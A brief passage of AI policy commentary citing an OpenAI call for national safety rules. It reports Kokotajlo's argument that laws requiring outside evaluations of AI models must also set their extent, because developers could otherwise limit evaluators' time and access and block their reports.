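OpenAI's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements and promised support for state bills until Congress acts. Kokotajlo wants the law to require outside evaluations and to specify how extensive they must be. If the law required only an evaluation, a developer could give evaluators four days with a heavily protected version of the model, under a contract that lets the developer block the report.
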